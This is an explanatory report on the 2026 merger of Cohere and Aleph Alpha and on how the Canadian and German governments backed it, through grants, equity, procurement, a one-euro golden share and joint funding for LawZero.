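# Canadian and German government backing for the Cohere–Aleph Alpha merger

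## The companies, the ministries and the forms of state support

Cohere, in Toronto, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, build artificial intelligence for businesses and public authorities. They announced in April 2026 that they would combine, and signed a binding agreement on 16 September 2026. Both home governments have backed the deal. Canada committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere in October 2026 in exchange for shares, and in November Germany's finance ministry approved a stake that costs the state one euro and carries special rights. Both governments broadly want the company to offer an alternative to American and Chinese AI, but they are on opposite sides of the sale because a Canadian company is buying what was for years Germany's best-known hope in the field.

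### Two unequal companies

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, founded it in 2019 with other former Google researchers. Its main product is Command, a series of large language models. It also offers specialised models for translation and search, a new model called Parse that converts documents into a format AI agents can process, and North, a workplace productivity service (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Customers pay to use the models over the internet or install them on their own machines, which suits banks and ministries that cannot let their files leave the premises. Cohere focuses less on consumers than OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to AFP's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). Its models also tend to be smaller than theirs.

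Deutscher puts Cohere's 2025 revenue at US$240 million. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* gives the same figure, but as annual recurring revenue, which is the yearly value of subscriptions active at a given moment and usually differs from the revenue received over the year. According to Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, Cohere reports that recurring revenue rose by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, and that its customer count grew twentyfold to 300, including the banks RBC and TD, Bell Canada, Fujitsu and PwC. That would mean it had about fifteen customers a year earlier, which is oddly few for a company with that revenue, so Cohere may not be counting everyone who pays it.

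Aleph Alpha was also founded in 2019. German media long described it as Europe's answer to OpenAI, and The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* describes how it lost that standing. In late 2023 the company announced a funding round of more than US$500 million from Schwarz Group, Bosch Ventures, SAP and others, but part of that was research, business and licensing commitments. (Deutscher counts only about US$126 million in venture funding in total.) In September 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever-larger models and turned to PhariaAI, a platform that lets customers use other companies' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had to step down as chief executive in October 2025, and in early 2026 the company cut around 50 jobs.

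Aleph Alpha still makes models, though smaller ones. dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) covers the autumn 2026 release of Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry. The company's engineers also build tests to check that a model works for a particular customer, and they help deploy it.

Aleph Alpha's customers are probably the more valuable part of the deal for Cohere. Germany's digital ministry and the state government of Baden-Württemberg have contracts with Aleph Alpha, and a source familiar with the plans told reporters that these were a major draw for Cohere. The German military also uses Aleph Alpha's technology (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere’s Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage*). Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Hemmadi that taking on Aleph Alpha's team was "a much faster way to scale the company in the region" than selling from Canada. She also thought it was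 too early to say whether Cohere would keep Aleph Alpha's technology.

Figures for Aleph Alpha's revenue are scarce. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, puts its 2023 revenue at less than €1 million. That figure predates PhariaAI and is hard to compare with Cohere's 2025 revenue. But even if Aleph Alpha's revenue had since grown fiftyfold, it would be at most about a quarter of Cohere's.

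### What the companies agreed

The companies have not published a price. In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the two together were valued at around US$20 billion, and *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) repeated the figure at the signing. Seven months before the *Financial Times* report, investors had valued Cohere alone at about US$7 billion. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026), writing for Reuters, cite the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* as reporting that Cohere's shareholders would hold around 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's around 10%. At a value of US$20 billion, Aleph Alpha's share would be worth about US$2 billion, which is a great deal for a company with its revenue. Cohere's share would be worth about US$18 billion, so most of the rise in value belongs to Cohere.

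Later valuations come from Cohere's 2026 Series E funding round. Bloomberg reported a pre-money valuation of US$20.5 billion, which excludes the new money raised in the round. Cohere gives a valuation of C$35.7 billion, or about US$25.5 billion. This is evidently the post-money figure, since it exceeds Bloomberg's by almost exactly the US$5 billion that the round could raise.

The combined company will keep the Cohere name and Gomez as its head. In April the plan was for a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany, but by September Cohere was describing itself as "dual-headquartered in Berlin and in Toronto", with Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. The combined company will have more than 1,000 staff, compared with over 500 at Cohere alone in April. When the deal closes, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become chief operating officer,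 and Samuel Weinbach, an Aleph Alpha co-founder, will become chief research officer.

Both companies call the deal a business combination or a merger. An anonymous source familiar with the deal told BetaKit that it was a purchase, because Cohere is the larger company. The source added that Cohere would stay majority Canadian-owned and keep its intellectual property in Canada. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the share split, the name and the chief executive also point to a purchase, as does a statement to Reuters by Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, that "We are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere". *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026), which draws on material from the German news agency dpa, likewise calls the deal a takeover in fact. "Business combination" is still accurate, since in accounting it covers any deal in which one company gains control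 of another's business, and it is more tactful towards the Germans than "takeover".

The deal still needed regulatory approval when it was signed, and the companies expected to close it before the end of 2026. In late October, Cohere was "in the final steps of acquiring" Aleph Alpha, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026).

### Schwarz Group, on every side of the table

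The most important private party is Schwarz Group, of Neckarsulm in southern Germany, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. It owns more than 20% of Aleph Alpha, and its influence there grew over 2025. Reto Spoerri, who joined Aleph Alpha as co-chief executive that August, had run Lidl's online business.

Its technology division, Schwarz Digits, operates a cloud service called STACKIT, which rents out computing power and storage from its own data centres. According to Hemmadi, the aim is to become the Amazon Web Services of Europe. CFi.CN reports that the group is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World*, the joint announcement of April 2026, describes STACKIT as the "technical backbone" of the venture.

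In the same announcement, Schwarz Group made a "structured financing commitment" of €500 million (about US$600 million) as lead investor in the Series E. That term leaves open how much of the money will buy shares and when, which is a reasonable question after Aleph Alpha's 2023 round.

Schwarz Group is a part-owner of Aleph Alpha and the lead investor in Cohere, to which it rents computing capacity. It is also a customer of Aleph Alpha and has rolled out the company's tools across its operations. The attraction for Berlin is that a German group with money at stake stays involved with the company after the sale. These ties also mean a German ministry that wants to run Cohere's models in Germany may end up renting the machines from one of Cohere's main investors.

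### The ministers

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney announced his country's stake in person. Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario, where Cohere is based. Hemmadi and a colleague have reported that Industry Minister Mélanie Joly thinks Canada needs global partners on AI to counter the "hyperscalers", the operators of the biggest cloud data centres.

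Solomon describes governments and businesses as caught between "either a hyperscaler or hegemon", meaning the American technology giants or China. He took the phrase from a speech at Davos in which Carney called for more cooperation among middle powers, countries such as Canada and Germany that have influence but are too small to dominate.

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, is Solomon's counterpart, and the two appeared together in Berlin when the companies announced their plan. Wildberger's ministry promotes the merger, which it says has high geostrategic and economic value, and was a customer of Aleph Alpha before the merger was planned. The finance ministry had to give its approval before the German state could take shares.

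### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Officials and executives on both sides justify the deal with the phrase "sovereign AI". The term broadly means AI that a country or organisation can run and govern under its own law, with control over its data. Some speakers use the term much more strictly than others.

In the loosest sense, sovereign AI is AI that keeps the customer's data in the customer's own country, and Riehl describes market demand in these terms. A German authority that ran Cohere's models on STACKIT's servers in Germany would have sovereign AI in this sense, regardless of who made the models.

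A stricter test is whose law binds the provider, since a government can make demands of a company at home even when its servers are abroad. Riehl counts Cohere and the French firm Mistral as the only leading AI laboratories outside the United States and China, and sees that as their appeal. The companies' definition in the April announcement also leans towards this test, saying that customers should be able to "choose, deploy and govern AI according to local laws". However, a German customer that chooses Cohere over an American provider still relies on a company bound by foreign law, though most would probably be more comfortable with Canadian law than American law.

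The merger affects ownership differently in Canada and Germany. Fortune (2026) describes sovereign AI as local companies building their own powerful models on local infrastructure, in line with national priorities. Pineau finds that governments want as much of the technology as possible in domestic hands, while companies mainly want to be sure that nobody can cut off their access. If ownership is the test, Cohere is sovereign AI for Canada as long as Canadians hold the majority. For Germany, the merged company is less sovereign than Aleph Alpha was alone, and The Decoder reads the takeover as a sign of Europe's dependence on others.

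The strictest test is whose chips do the computing. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design many of the chips used for AI, so a government that insisted on domestic chips would have very few suppliers to choose from. Torys' *AI firm Cohere raises US$500 million* (2025) records that both companies were already shareholders in Cohere in 2025.

Carney uses "sovereignty" in several of these senses at once. In *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), a release from the Prime Minister of Canada's office, he ties it to the ability to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms", which is a claim about who makes the technology. The same release promises customers control over where their data is stored and who can see it, which is much easier to deliver.

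### Five forms of state support

"Backing" can also mean anything from a minister praising a company to a treasury buying a tenth of it. Of the two, only the purchase commits public money and gives the government an ownership stake.

| Form | What the state gives | What it can demand in return |
|---|---|---|
| Public praise | A minister's time and reputation | Nothing that it could enforce |
| Grant | Money that it does not expect back | Spending on the agreed purpose |
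| Equity | Money for shares, which may gain or lose value | A part of any gain, plus whatever conditions it negotiates |
| Purchasing | Orders, and with them steady revenue | A product that works, on the contract's terms |
| Special rights | Often very little money | Powers beyond what its share of the capital would bring |

Both governments have offered plenty of praise for the merger. Solomon told BetaKit that it was "a big moment for Canadian AI", and Wildberger predicted that it would produce a global AI champion. Such praise may help a company that sells to other governments, but it does not commit either government to any action.

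Canada's federal government committed C$240 million to Cohere's Canadian data centre project, the form of support closest to a grant. BetaKit calls the money an investment but doesn't mention the government receiving shares in return. The commitment came before the merger plan, so it counts as support for Cohere, not for the merger.

Public equity investment in Cohere also began before the October announcement. The Business Development Bank of Canada, which the federal government owns, committed US$100 million together with Nexxus Capital Management in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). The October 2026 investment differed in scale and terms. The government will pay in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its promises on jobs and investment in Canada. Paying in stages gives the government leverage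 over the company that it would lose by paying everything upfront.

Government purchasing is a less visible form of support. For a young company, a public contract can be worth more than the money it brings in, because one large public customer reassures the next. Berlin plans to act as an anchor customer, an early buyer big enough to give a supplier steady demand, and to favour sovereign AI in public procurement. In Canada, Cohere has secured what Hemmadi calls its first significant federal contract, with the innovation department. It also has a memorandum of understanding on the use of its tools across the public service, but this is a statement of intent, and any orders have to follow separately.

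Special rights differ from other forms of support because the state may pay almost nothing and still obtain a lot. When a government holds them, they are often called a golden share. Germany's one-euro stake is of this kind, and Wildberger's ministry expects it to secure jobs, research and investment in the country. A company has no reason to grant such powers for a euro, but Germany could also offer government orders and its consent to the takeover, which needed approval from several authorities, including the German government.

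## Government support before the agreement was signed, 2024 to August 2026

Canada began funding Cohere sixteen months before the two companies announced their merger plan, and Germany was a customer of Aleph Alpha when it still hoped to compete with OpenAI. Most public support in these years therefore went to one company or the other. The two governments started backing the combination only in April 2026.

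### Canada's C$240 million for computing power

On 6 December 2024 Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's deputy prime minister and finance minister, promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power, or "compute". AI companies need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run their models, and many Canadian firms rent these from data centres abroad. The money came from the C$2 billion Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which the government had published the day before. According to Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute* (2024), it belonged to a C$700 million portion for drawing private investment into Canadian data centres. Cohere was promised up to about a third of that portion.

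Freeland hoped that a fairly small amount of public money would prompt a much larger private investment. With federal help, Cohere could raise enough private capital to become a big, dependable customer for computing power, which would give a partner reason to build a data centre worth several billion dollars. Freeland describes this as "investing together with Cohere" in the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024), but in practice it is closer to a subsidy for a very large computing bill than to joint ownership.

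Anita Anand, then the innovation minister, finalised the support on 20 March 2025. The Government of Canada (2025) put the total cost of Cohere's project at C$725 million, so the federal share could reach about a third. The Logic's *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan* reports that the money would buy processing power from a new data centre belonging to CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. Cohere planned to train some of its language models there, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. CoreWeave builds and runs the site in Cambridge, Ontario, and Cohere is the anchor tenant.

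This arrangement counts as sovereign AI if the term only means keeping data and computing inside the country. It does less well under a stricter definition based on whose law binds the provider, because an American company operates the machines.

Few conditions on the Canadian funding are public. The Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*, a statement on the project's environmental effects, classes the money as a "contribution". In Canadian federal spending, that means a payment under an agreement with conditions, which the recipient may or may not have to repay. Cohere presumably accepted some conditions, but neither the 2024 announcement nor the 2025 one mentions repayment, a number of jobs or shares for the government. The statement predicts high-skilled jobs, more domestic computing capacity and possibly an indirect rise in greenhouse gas emissions.

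It is also unclear how much Canada has received for the money. Both announcements gave 2025 as the year the data centre would open. The environmental statement is undated but was written after March 2025, and it still uses the future tense: Cohere "will receive" the contribution and "will act" as anchor tenant. This is weak evidence of a delay, but it suggests that at least some of the money had not yet reached Cohere. None of these documents gives an amount already paid.

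### Joly's pledge to "build Cohere"

By September 2025, when Mélanie Joly and Evan Solomon took part in the ALL IN conference in Montréal, Canadian ministers were treating Cohere's success as a policy goal in itself. Scale AI, one of Canada's five federally backed innovation clusters, organises the annual AI conference. The Government of Canada's *Ministers Joly and Solomon meet the future of AI at ALL IN* (2025) lists the two ministers' meetings with Canadian and foreign AI leaders as part of the effort to develop AI.

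On 24 September, Cohere had announced the US$100 million from the Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus. According to Bloomberg, the existing shareholders that took part in the wider round included the Public Sector Pension Investment Board, which manages pension money for federal employees. The board invests to pay pensions and works at arm's length from ministers, so its stake is weak evidence of government policy. The development bank's investment is better evidence of what the Canadian government wanted, because the bank has a public mandate to support Canadian business.

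The next day Aidan Gomez sat on stage with Solomon and executives from two of Canada's biggest companies, and they discussed, among other things, how to build ten more Coheres. Joly then closed the conference by promising, "We will build Cohere and we will make it a Canadian champion." She gave economic growth as the reason. Soltys (2025), the editor-in chief of the technology news site BetaKit, called this a clear statement of intent, much more pointed than the usual praise for a local success. He also wrote that governments are "generally bad at picking winners".

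Joly attached no sum or deadline to the pledge and did not explain how the government would "build" a private company. Solomon pointed several times that week to the November budget for new measures, and he appointed a 26-member task force to help write a new national AI strategy. The government did not set out a way to buy shares in such companies until June 2026.

By publicly promising to make Cohere a champion, the minister made it harder to refuse the company later, even though Canada had not yet spent anything on the pledge. Cohere's executives could work this out too.

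### Germany's champion runs into trouble

Aleph Alpha presented itself as an AI company built on "European values" such as transparency and compliance with the law. In April 2022 it released Luminous, a model that worked with images and with text in five languages. ChatGPT came out seven months later and turned AI from a research field into a competition for capital and users.

By September 2024, people close to Aleph Alpha were telling reporters that slow decisions and the pressures of being a national champion had held the company back. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, agreed in Fortune (2024) that it should have been moving faster but maintained that its strategy was more developed than its rivals'. "Nobody knows how to build business models that make any sense," he said.

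Government support for Aleph Alpha consisted largely of attention and of federal and state contracts. Those contracts could not pay for the computing power its American competitors were buying, and the company's standing as a national hope probably made each setback more visible.

Karsten Wildberger's digital ministry was created only in May 2025, and Andrulis stepped down as Aleph Alpha's chief executive five months later. Wildberger therefore had little time to rescue the company as an independent rival to OpenAI, even if he had wanted to. A merger with a larger company from a friendly country offered him a way to keep Aleph Alpha's engineers working in Germany and still describe the combined company as a champion.

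### The joint declarations

Meanwhile, Solomon and Wildberger agreed to create a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance when they met on 8 December 2025 during a gathering of G7 technology ministers in Montréal. The Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger* (2025) lists the alliance's subjects as AI, digital sovereignty, digital infrastructure, quantum technology and cooperation on startups.

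The ministers made few firm commitments. They said they would complete a separate declaration on AI "in the coming months", name contacts in each ministry and draw up a workplan. They suggested that the declaration cover topics including computing infrastructure, safety, the movement of skilled workers, the most advanced models and the use of AI in industry. The statement mentions no budget for any of these.

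An accompanying release, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025), relates more closely to the later merger. In it, the ministers stress the importance of "commercial champions capable of competing globally" and include large language models in the alliance. The most concrete plan is that, from January 2026, Canada's National Research Council and the German research ministry would invite proposals for joint quantum technology projects. The release gives no sum for that either.

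Solomon and Wildberger signed the promised Joint Declaration of Intent on Artificial Intelligence on 14 February 2026, alongside the Munich Security Conference. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the declaration focuses on secure computing infrastructure, research and its commercial use, and the shortage of skilled people. The ministers also launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, hoping to work with other trusted countries and depend less on foreign technology.

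German coverage made the plans sound more specific. heise online's *Bridging the Atlantic* reports that the two countries intended to expand data centres through joint investment models, taking energy use into account, and to cooperate on defence and semiconductors. It also links the declaration to tension with Washington over tariffs and technology, which had given both countries a reason to look for partners elsewhere. However, the joint investment was only a plan, and the Canadian release contains no funding figure.

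The declaration very probably binds neither government. "Declaration of intent" is the usual diplomatic title for a text that creates no legal duties. Canada and Germany had already used it in August 2025 for a declaration on critical minerals. *Joint Declaration of Intent between Canada and Germany on Critical Minerals Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2025) states that it "is not legally binding and does not create any financial commitment". The AI declaration could differ, but it would be surprising if two digital ministers had accepted stronger obligations under the same title.

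By June 2026, the ministers had mostly set up regular contacts, but officials described the partnership as having moved into practice. Wildberger said in Munich that the February declaration took the Digital Alliance "from vision to implementation". In June, the governments added a partnership on semiconductor supply chains. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains* (2026) also describes the February declaration as the step that put the alliance into operation.

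The December and February releases do not mention Cohere or Aleph Alpha. The February release singles out LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, as a possible partner. The agreements are therefore weak evidence that the governments arranged the merger, which also made commercial sense for both companies. They show that the two ministers already knew each other and both spoke of champions and sovereignty before the deal.

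### The announcement in Berlin

Both governments knew about the merger talks before the public did. A source familiar with the matter told The Logic that the companies were keeping Ottawa and Berlin informed. Wildberger would not confirm a deal but told the same outlet that it "would send a very strong signal" if leading AI companies from the two countries joined forces. He added that Germany and Europe needed strong companies that could combine research, products and sovereign infrastructure. This was unusually warm language for a deal that German authorities would still have to approve. In Canada, Joly was the minister in charge of the Investment Canada Act, under which Ottawa reviews foreign investments.

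The companies announced their plan in Berlin on 24 April 2026. Solomon and Wildberger stood on stage with Gomez, Samuel Weinbach of Aleph Alpha and Rolf Schumann of Schwarz Digits. Reuters' *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* (2026) reported that Cohere had agreed to buy the German firm, but the companies' joint release from Schwarz Digits described only a "plan to join forces" that still needed the consent of shareholders and authorities.

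That morning, Wildberger made his best-known remark on the merger. "A global AI champion will emerge", he said, one that would combine research from Heidelberg and Toronto and make it competitive worldwide, according to heise online's *AI Collaboration*. *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* repeats the remark without a date in its November report on Germany's one-euro stake, so a reader could easily mistake his prediction about a merger the companies had not yet signed for a comment on the stake.

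He joked that the company had "German-Canadian citizenship" and called Canada a friend as well as a partner. At the press conference, he described the merger as "a strong signal for the country as an AI hub", according to MLex's *Cohere-Aleph Alpha merger ‘strong signal for Germany as an AI hub’* (2026), and argued that Germany needed AI developments of its own. That argument was slightly awkward because the deal would leave Canadians in charge of the company, and he may have joked about citizenship to get around the problem.

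Solomon had an easier case to make because the buyer was Canadian. He spoke of a "huge market for trustworthy AI applications" and said that Canada wanted access to markets where people shared its values. BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian AI firm Cohere to merge with German company Aleph Alpha* (2026) quotes a written statement in which he presented the deal as an example of "how trusted allies can work together to build sovereign AI capacity". The Wire Report's *'It fits our sovereignty'* (2026) takes its headline from what he said after returning to Ottawa.

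Solomon also used the merger to defend the Digital Alliance. Hemmadi points out that Canada has signed many such cooperation agreements, and Solomon told him the merger was proof from the private sector that this one was more than words. Solomon also said the two countries had "a very healthy pipeline of projects" on research, investment and safety. But the companies had their own reasons to merge, and their deal does not show whether the governments will carry out the rest of their plans.

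Several people made promises that day, of very different strength:

- Schwarz Group offered the only large sum, its €500 million in structured financing for Cohere. The money was private, and the companies described it as something that the group intended to provide.
- Both governments promised to go on supporting the combined company, according to Hemmadi, but named no amount. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha merge into a $20B transatlantic AI company* (2026) adds that the German government was "set to become an anchor customer".
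- Gomez promised that Aleph Alpha's workforce would grow as part of Cohere. Cohere would remain Canadian-owned, as Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*, reported.
- Those involved assured Germans that the company would respect European wishes on sovereignty. heise online observed that no standard rules for this existed yet.

The last of these was probably the most important for Germany and the hardest to enforce. When the ministers vouched for the company's European credentials in April, the European Commission was still preparing the Cloud and AI Development Act, a law that could set criteria for companies supplying AI to public authorities and critical services. If the criteria covered only server location, the merged company could meet them by using Schwarz's German data centres. If they required European ownership, a Canadian company would have difficulty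 qualifying, however friendly the two governments were.

Solomon said "We take care of our champions" when asked about government help for such companies. He was referring to public contracts, and Cohere already had one with the innovation department. Six weeks later, his government gave itself another way to help these companies.

### Canada decides to buy shares

Mark Carney's government published its national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026) describes a plan to take stakes in the country's most promising AI firms to speed up the creation of "national champions". The main new instrument was the C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which would offer companies flexible capital to expand and allow the federal government to become a shareholder "at times".

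Canadians often complain that promising companies move to the United States because it offers more customers and investors. In response, the government argues in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that Canada should follow France, Japan and "now the United States" in taking shares in its best technology companies. It hopes that this will keep the companies and their intellectual property in the country, secure the supply of AI and give Canadians a share of the profits.

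Shares fit the last of these aims well, and Solomon told BetaKit that Canadians "should be able to share in the upside". But a small shareholding does not by itself stop a company from moving abroad. The government would need conditions in the investment agreement to do that, and the strategy does not specify what those might be.

This was a change of method. Ottawa had mostly avoided buying shares in startups directly, as BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder* (2026) explains. Instead, it gave money to venture capital firms, which chose the companies, or gave companies grants and loans. Both approaches kept ministers at some distance from choosing winners.

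Critics wanted the government to keep its distance from individual companies. Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents technology companies, feared "strange and counterproductive incentives" and disliked government making discretionary choices about individual firms. Lucy Hargreaves, who runs the policy group Build Canada, objected that the plan made the government the venture capitalist when it should have been freeing private capital. The heads of two Canadian software companies, Shelby Austin of Arteria AI and Jack Newton of Clio, also had reservations about the government picking winners.

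Ben Bergen, who heads the Canadian venture capital association, was more hopeful. He believed the fund would take minority positions on market terms, which should attract private investors. Patrick Pichette of Inovia Capital has also supported concentrating public resources on fewer companies, although Inovia has invested in Cohere and stands to gain from that approach. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, called the steps "broadly great" and said it would take time to judge their effect.

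The critics' worry probably applies to Cohere more than to most companies, since Joly had already promised to make it a champion.

In the strategy, the government counts Cohere among "only a handful of frontier model companies in the world" and devotes a page to Cohere and LawZero as Canada's two organisations at the front of the field. It also promises to keep the country's ability to build large AI models at home while helping to export them. But the strategy is written as a policy for Canadian AI companies in general. Its profile of Cohere does not mention Aleph Alpha, and its equity provisions do not mention the merger.

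The fund was also small for a company of Cohere's size. At the US$20 billion valuation then reported in the press (about C$28 billion), the entire C$500 million would have bought less than 2% of the merged company. The strategy mentions one possible source of money for a larger stake, the new federal sovereign wealth fund, which could support "emerging national champions" where appropriate. BetaKit puts that fund at C$25 billion.

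In June, a senior official told reporters that more details of the Tech Growth Fund would follow in the coming months, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026). The strategy also committed Ottawa to becoming an anchor customer for Canadian AI firms and to expanding the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany, so that allies could share AI models and infrastructure and open public procurement to one another's national champions. Access to allied procurement could be worth more to Cohere than a small shareholding, since it might bring orders from several governments.

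### Berlin's hopes for European models

Germany announced no comparable fund for buying into the company that summer, but Wildberger claimed political credit for the merger. On 7 May 2026 he told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that Germany should build AI as well as use it, and that this required its own rules, infrastructure and ecosystem. He used the merger as his example of how powerfully government support for European models was working. He said the companies were growing together into a German-Canadian champion worth around US$20 billion, with Schwarz Group as the sovereign infrastructure partner (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*).

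Wildberger's claim gave his ministry too much credit, since private companies had negotiated the deal and a private group had offered the money. By citing the US$20 billion figure, which came from the press, he also gave it a minister's authority. Later in the same speech, two weeks after the merger announcement, he said that trust comes from delivery and not from announcements.

*Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026) reports the ministry's hope in July that European AI models would establish themselves over time and reduce dependence on the United States and China. The merger complicates this hope, since models from a Canadian-controlled company would reduce that dependence without being clearly European.

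### Promised and paid by the end of August

| Public commitment | Sum | Tied to the merger? | Paid by August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's contribution to Cohere's computing project | Up to C$240 million | No | Unclear; the federal documents give no amount |
| Business Development Bank of Canada, with Nexxus | US$100 million together | No | Very probably |
| Joly's pledge to "build Cohere" | None | No | Nothing to pay |
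| Digital Alliance and AI declaration | None | No | Nothing to pay |
| Both governments' promise of continued support | None | Yes | Nothing to pay |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | C$500 million for all firms | No | Details still to come in June |

The development bank's money is the most likely to have reached Cohere, because it was part of the second close of a funding round, and investors normally pay at closing. Nexxus supplied an unknown part of the US$100 million, so the public share was smaller than that. It is less clear how much of the C$240 million had been paid. That figure was a ceiling, and federal contributions of this type normally reimburse a company for costs as it incurs them, so the amount paid would depend on how much computing power Cohere had bought.

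Neither government had announced any funding for the merger itself. Canada's policy allowed it to buy shares, and it had a minister's pledge to keep. Germany still had to decide whether to approve the sale.

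## How officials presented the agreement at its signing in September 2026

Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed their agreement before Germany had approved the merger. Aidan Gomez told the ALL IN conference in Montréal on 16 September 2026 that the two companies had agreed terms. At the conference the same day, ministers Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger made a joint announcement that included public funding for LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit. The press mostly quoted them on safe and ethical AI in general. In April, they had stood beside the companies' executives and praised the merger itself.

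### Two announcements in Montréal

Germany was the conference's guest country that year, as the Government of Canada had announced in February. Wildberger led a delegation of more than 50 German business leaders, according to BetaKit's sponsored preview, *Global AI leaders on the agenda at ALL IN 2026* (2026). The organisers had expected more than 7,500 people, and 10,000 from 50 countries attended, according to ALL IN (2026).

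Riehl reported the merger news at about 10:20 a.m., and LawZero (2026) announced its funding at noon. Both announcements involved Canada, Germany and AI, so a headline about the two countries joining forces could easily be mistaken for one about the merger.

The companies had only a plan in April, but in September they signed what Cohere calls a "definitive business combination agreement". Such an agreement normally obliges both sides to complete a deal once its conditions are met, and this one still needed regulators' consent. In its press release, Cohere (2026) reaffirmed its commitment to invest in both "home countries", though the headline summary gave no sum. It also promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". This promise was probably aimed mainly at the German government, which later took a one-euro stake with special rights, as *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem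 Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* reports.

On stage, Gomez said, "We're creating a Canadian-German champion at the frontier on the world stage." Until then, mostly government officials had used the word "champion", including Joly, Solomon and Wildberger. Gomez added "Canadian-German", a tactful description given that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha.

Riehl quotes Gomez and Samuel Weinbach of Aleph Alpha but no minister. Kervin (2026) mentions Gomez's "government co-panelists" in *AI companies need to show their work*, so officials did share a stage with him at some point that day. It is unclear whether Solomon or Wildberger was among them, or what they said about the deal.

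Both ministers had reason to be careful. German authorities had not yet approved the sale, and Canada was reportedly negotiating to invest in Cohere. The week before the signing, the *Globe and Mail* reported that Cohere was close to raising between US$2 billion and US$3 billion. McLauchlan, who also cites that newspaper's reporting, includes the Canadian government among the investors in the talks. Praising a company makes it slightly harder for a government to negotiate over its shares. But Joly had promised to "build Cohere" despite this, and Wildberger had praised the merger in April despite the pending approval. Both may well have praised it again in September without being quoted.

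### Up to C$300 million for LawZero

McLauchlan later described the ministers' announcement as "more collaboration" between Canada and Germany. Its main concrete element was up to C$300 million in joint funding for LawZero.

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build AI that he considers safer than commercial systems. Many AI companies are building agents, which act on their own to reach a goal. LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is meant to analyse information and give evidence-based answers without pursuing goals of its own, according to Fortin (2026), in *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio*. LawZero hopes to use it as a safeguard on other advanced models and as an aid to scientific discovery.

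Fortin reports three uses for the money and plans connected with it:

- LawZero will enlarge its international scientific team.
- It will acquire a high-capacity computing system, part of it in Canada in partnership with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.
- It plans to open an office in Berlin to expand its work in Europe.

Fortin gives no dates for any of this. AFP describes the LawZero funding as one commitment "among other things", so the governments may have agreed on more, but AFP doesn't list any others.

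The C$300 million total is a maximum. LawZero and Fortin both write "up to", though AFP omits the qualifier. Neither AFP nor Fortin says how the two countries will split the sum or when they will pay it. The money had been announced as of 16 September, but there is no sign that LawZero had received any of it.

Canada had been preparing its LawZero funding since the winter. The February declaration on AI identified LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. Five days after signing it, Solomon said in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of the organisation (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). Cohere and Aleph Alpha didn't announce their plan until two months later, so the LawZero money shouldn't count as support for the merger, despite the shared date. It is better evidence for the wider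 alliance between the two governments, because at least one item in a non-committal declaration had led to funding within seven months.

LawZero reportedly started with US$30 million from donors, so the new funding could be about seven times as much. In February it was hoping to grow to more than 200 staff. For 200 people, C$300 million would be C$1.5 million each, so presumably much of it will go on computing or has to last for several years.

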